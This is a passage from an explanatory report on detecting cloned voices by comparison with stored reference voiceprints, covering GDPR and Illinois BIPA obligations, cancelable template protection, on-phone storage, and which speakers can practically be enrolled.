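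Adding a reference voice can change a detection service's legal position because Article 9 depends on why the data is processed. A detector that only looks for signs of synthesis arguably doesn't process speech to identify anyone, although the recording is still personal data. A system that compares the caller with a named customer does process speech to identify someone, and it also computes an embedding of every caller, including people who never enrolled.

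Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 names voiceprints but does not define them, which leaves room for dispute over whether a plain recording counts as one. Under section 15, a company must tell people in writing why it is collecting their voiceprints and how long it will keep them, and must get a written release. It must destroy a voiceprint once the original purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The rules are this strict because, according to the act's findings, people can change a social security number after a leak but not their biometric features.

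The bank in this example would probably not have these duties, because section 25 exempts financial institutions covered by the privacy rules of the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The exemption does not explicitly cover outside contractors, so a detection company that stored voiceprints for the bank could not assume it was exempt too.

### Protecting the stored template

Template protection stores a transformed version of the embedding that the bank can cancel and replace. In a simple method, the bank draws secret random directions and stores one bit for each, recording whether the embedding points towards or away from it. At each call, the bank transforms the new embedding in the same way and counts the bits that differ from the stored template. After a leak, it draws new directions and makes a new template from the same voice.

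The loss of accuracy depends on the number of bits. Two embeddings at an angle θ differ in each bit with probability θ/π. If two recordings of the customer have a cosine similarity of 0.7, about 25% of their bits differ, compared with about 40% for the customer and an impostor with a similarity of 0.3. With 192 bits, that means about 49 differences for the customer and 77 for the impostor, and each count typically varies at random by six or seven. The two ranges overlap slightly, which adds an error rate of about 1%. With four times as many bits, the added error almost disappears.

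Real voices vary more than this example assumes, but a related result suggests that coarse bits can work well. The watermark by Zheng and colleagues also kept only one bit per embedding value, and it still identified speakers with an EER of about 1%. However, bits that are accurate enough to recognise a customer can also be used to track that customer.

Someone who steals both the bits and the secret directions can estimate the original embedding, and the estimate improves with more bits. The bank would therefore have to store the directions separately from the bits, for instance in secure hardware. Comparing encrypted embeddings would avoid exposing them during the check, but would be slower. Neither approach stops an impostor whose voice clone produces a matching embedding.

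### Keeping the reference on a phone

If the customer's phone stores the reference and makes the comparison, the bank has no central database for a thief to copy. The comparison can be just as accurate if the phone can run the same neural network. When the customer calls through the bank's app, the phone could check the voice and send the bank a signed result.

A fraudster will call from a different phone, which has no reference. The bank could refuse voice requests from unregistered phones, but then the voice comparison would add little to the security the phone already provides. The bank could instead send the suspicious recording to the real customer's phone for checking, but that would delay the call and might reveal an innocent caller's conversation to someone else.

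Local storage suits the person receiving a call better. A phone could learn the voices of the owner's relatives and colleagues from earlier calls and warn the owner when a caller who claims to be one of them sounds different. But the voiceprints would belong to those relatives and colleagues, who would have to trust every phone that stores one.

### Who can enrol?

Public figures are the easiest people to protect by comparing suspect audio with stored recordings. A newsroom can collect hundreds of genuine recordings of a president, and storing them exposes little that someone cloning the voice could not already find online. The GDPR has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but it is less clear that giving a speech also makes the speaker's voiceprint public.

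Pianese and colleagues suggest that someone accused on the basis of a fake recording could supply new voice samples to disprove it. Investigators would have to be careful about accepting these samples, because a politician who really had made the remarks could speak differently or use a very different microphone so that the genuine recording didn't match.

Bank customers can enrol too, as long as the bank first confirms their identity another way. Otherwise a fraudster could enrol a clone and lock out the real customer. But enrolling customers doesn't protect the bank from every impersonation. In the Fideuram fraud, the fraudsters cloned the voice of a well-known business lawyer. To compare the clone with the lawyer's real voice, the bank would have needed reliable recordings of someone outside the company, and a reason to check them during the call.

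When the speaker is unknown, a detector has no stored voice sample to compare and has to rely on the recording itself. A whistleblower's anonymous recording can matter a great deal, although Pianese and colleagues find it hard to imagine any anonymous recording important enough to need checking. Asking the whistleblower for a voice sample would defeat the purpose of staying anonymous. When a fraudster invents a police officer or a bank employee, there is no real person whose voice could be compared with the recording.
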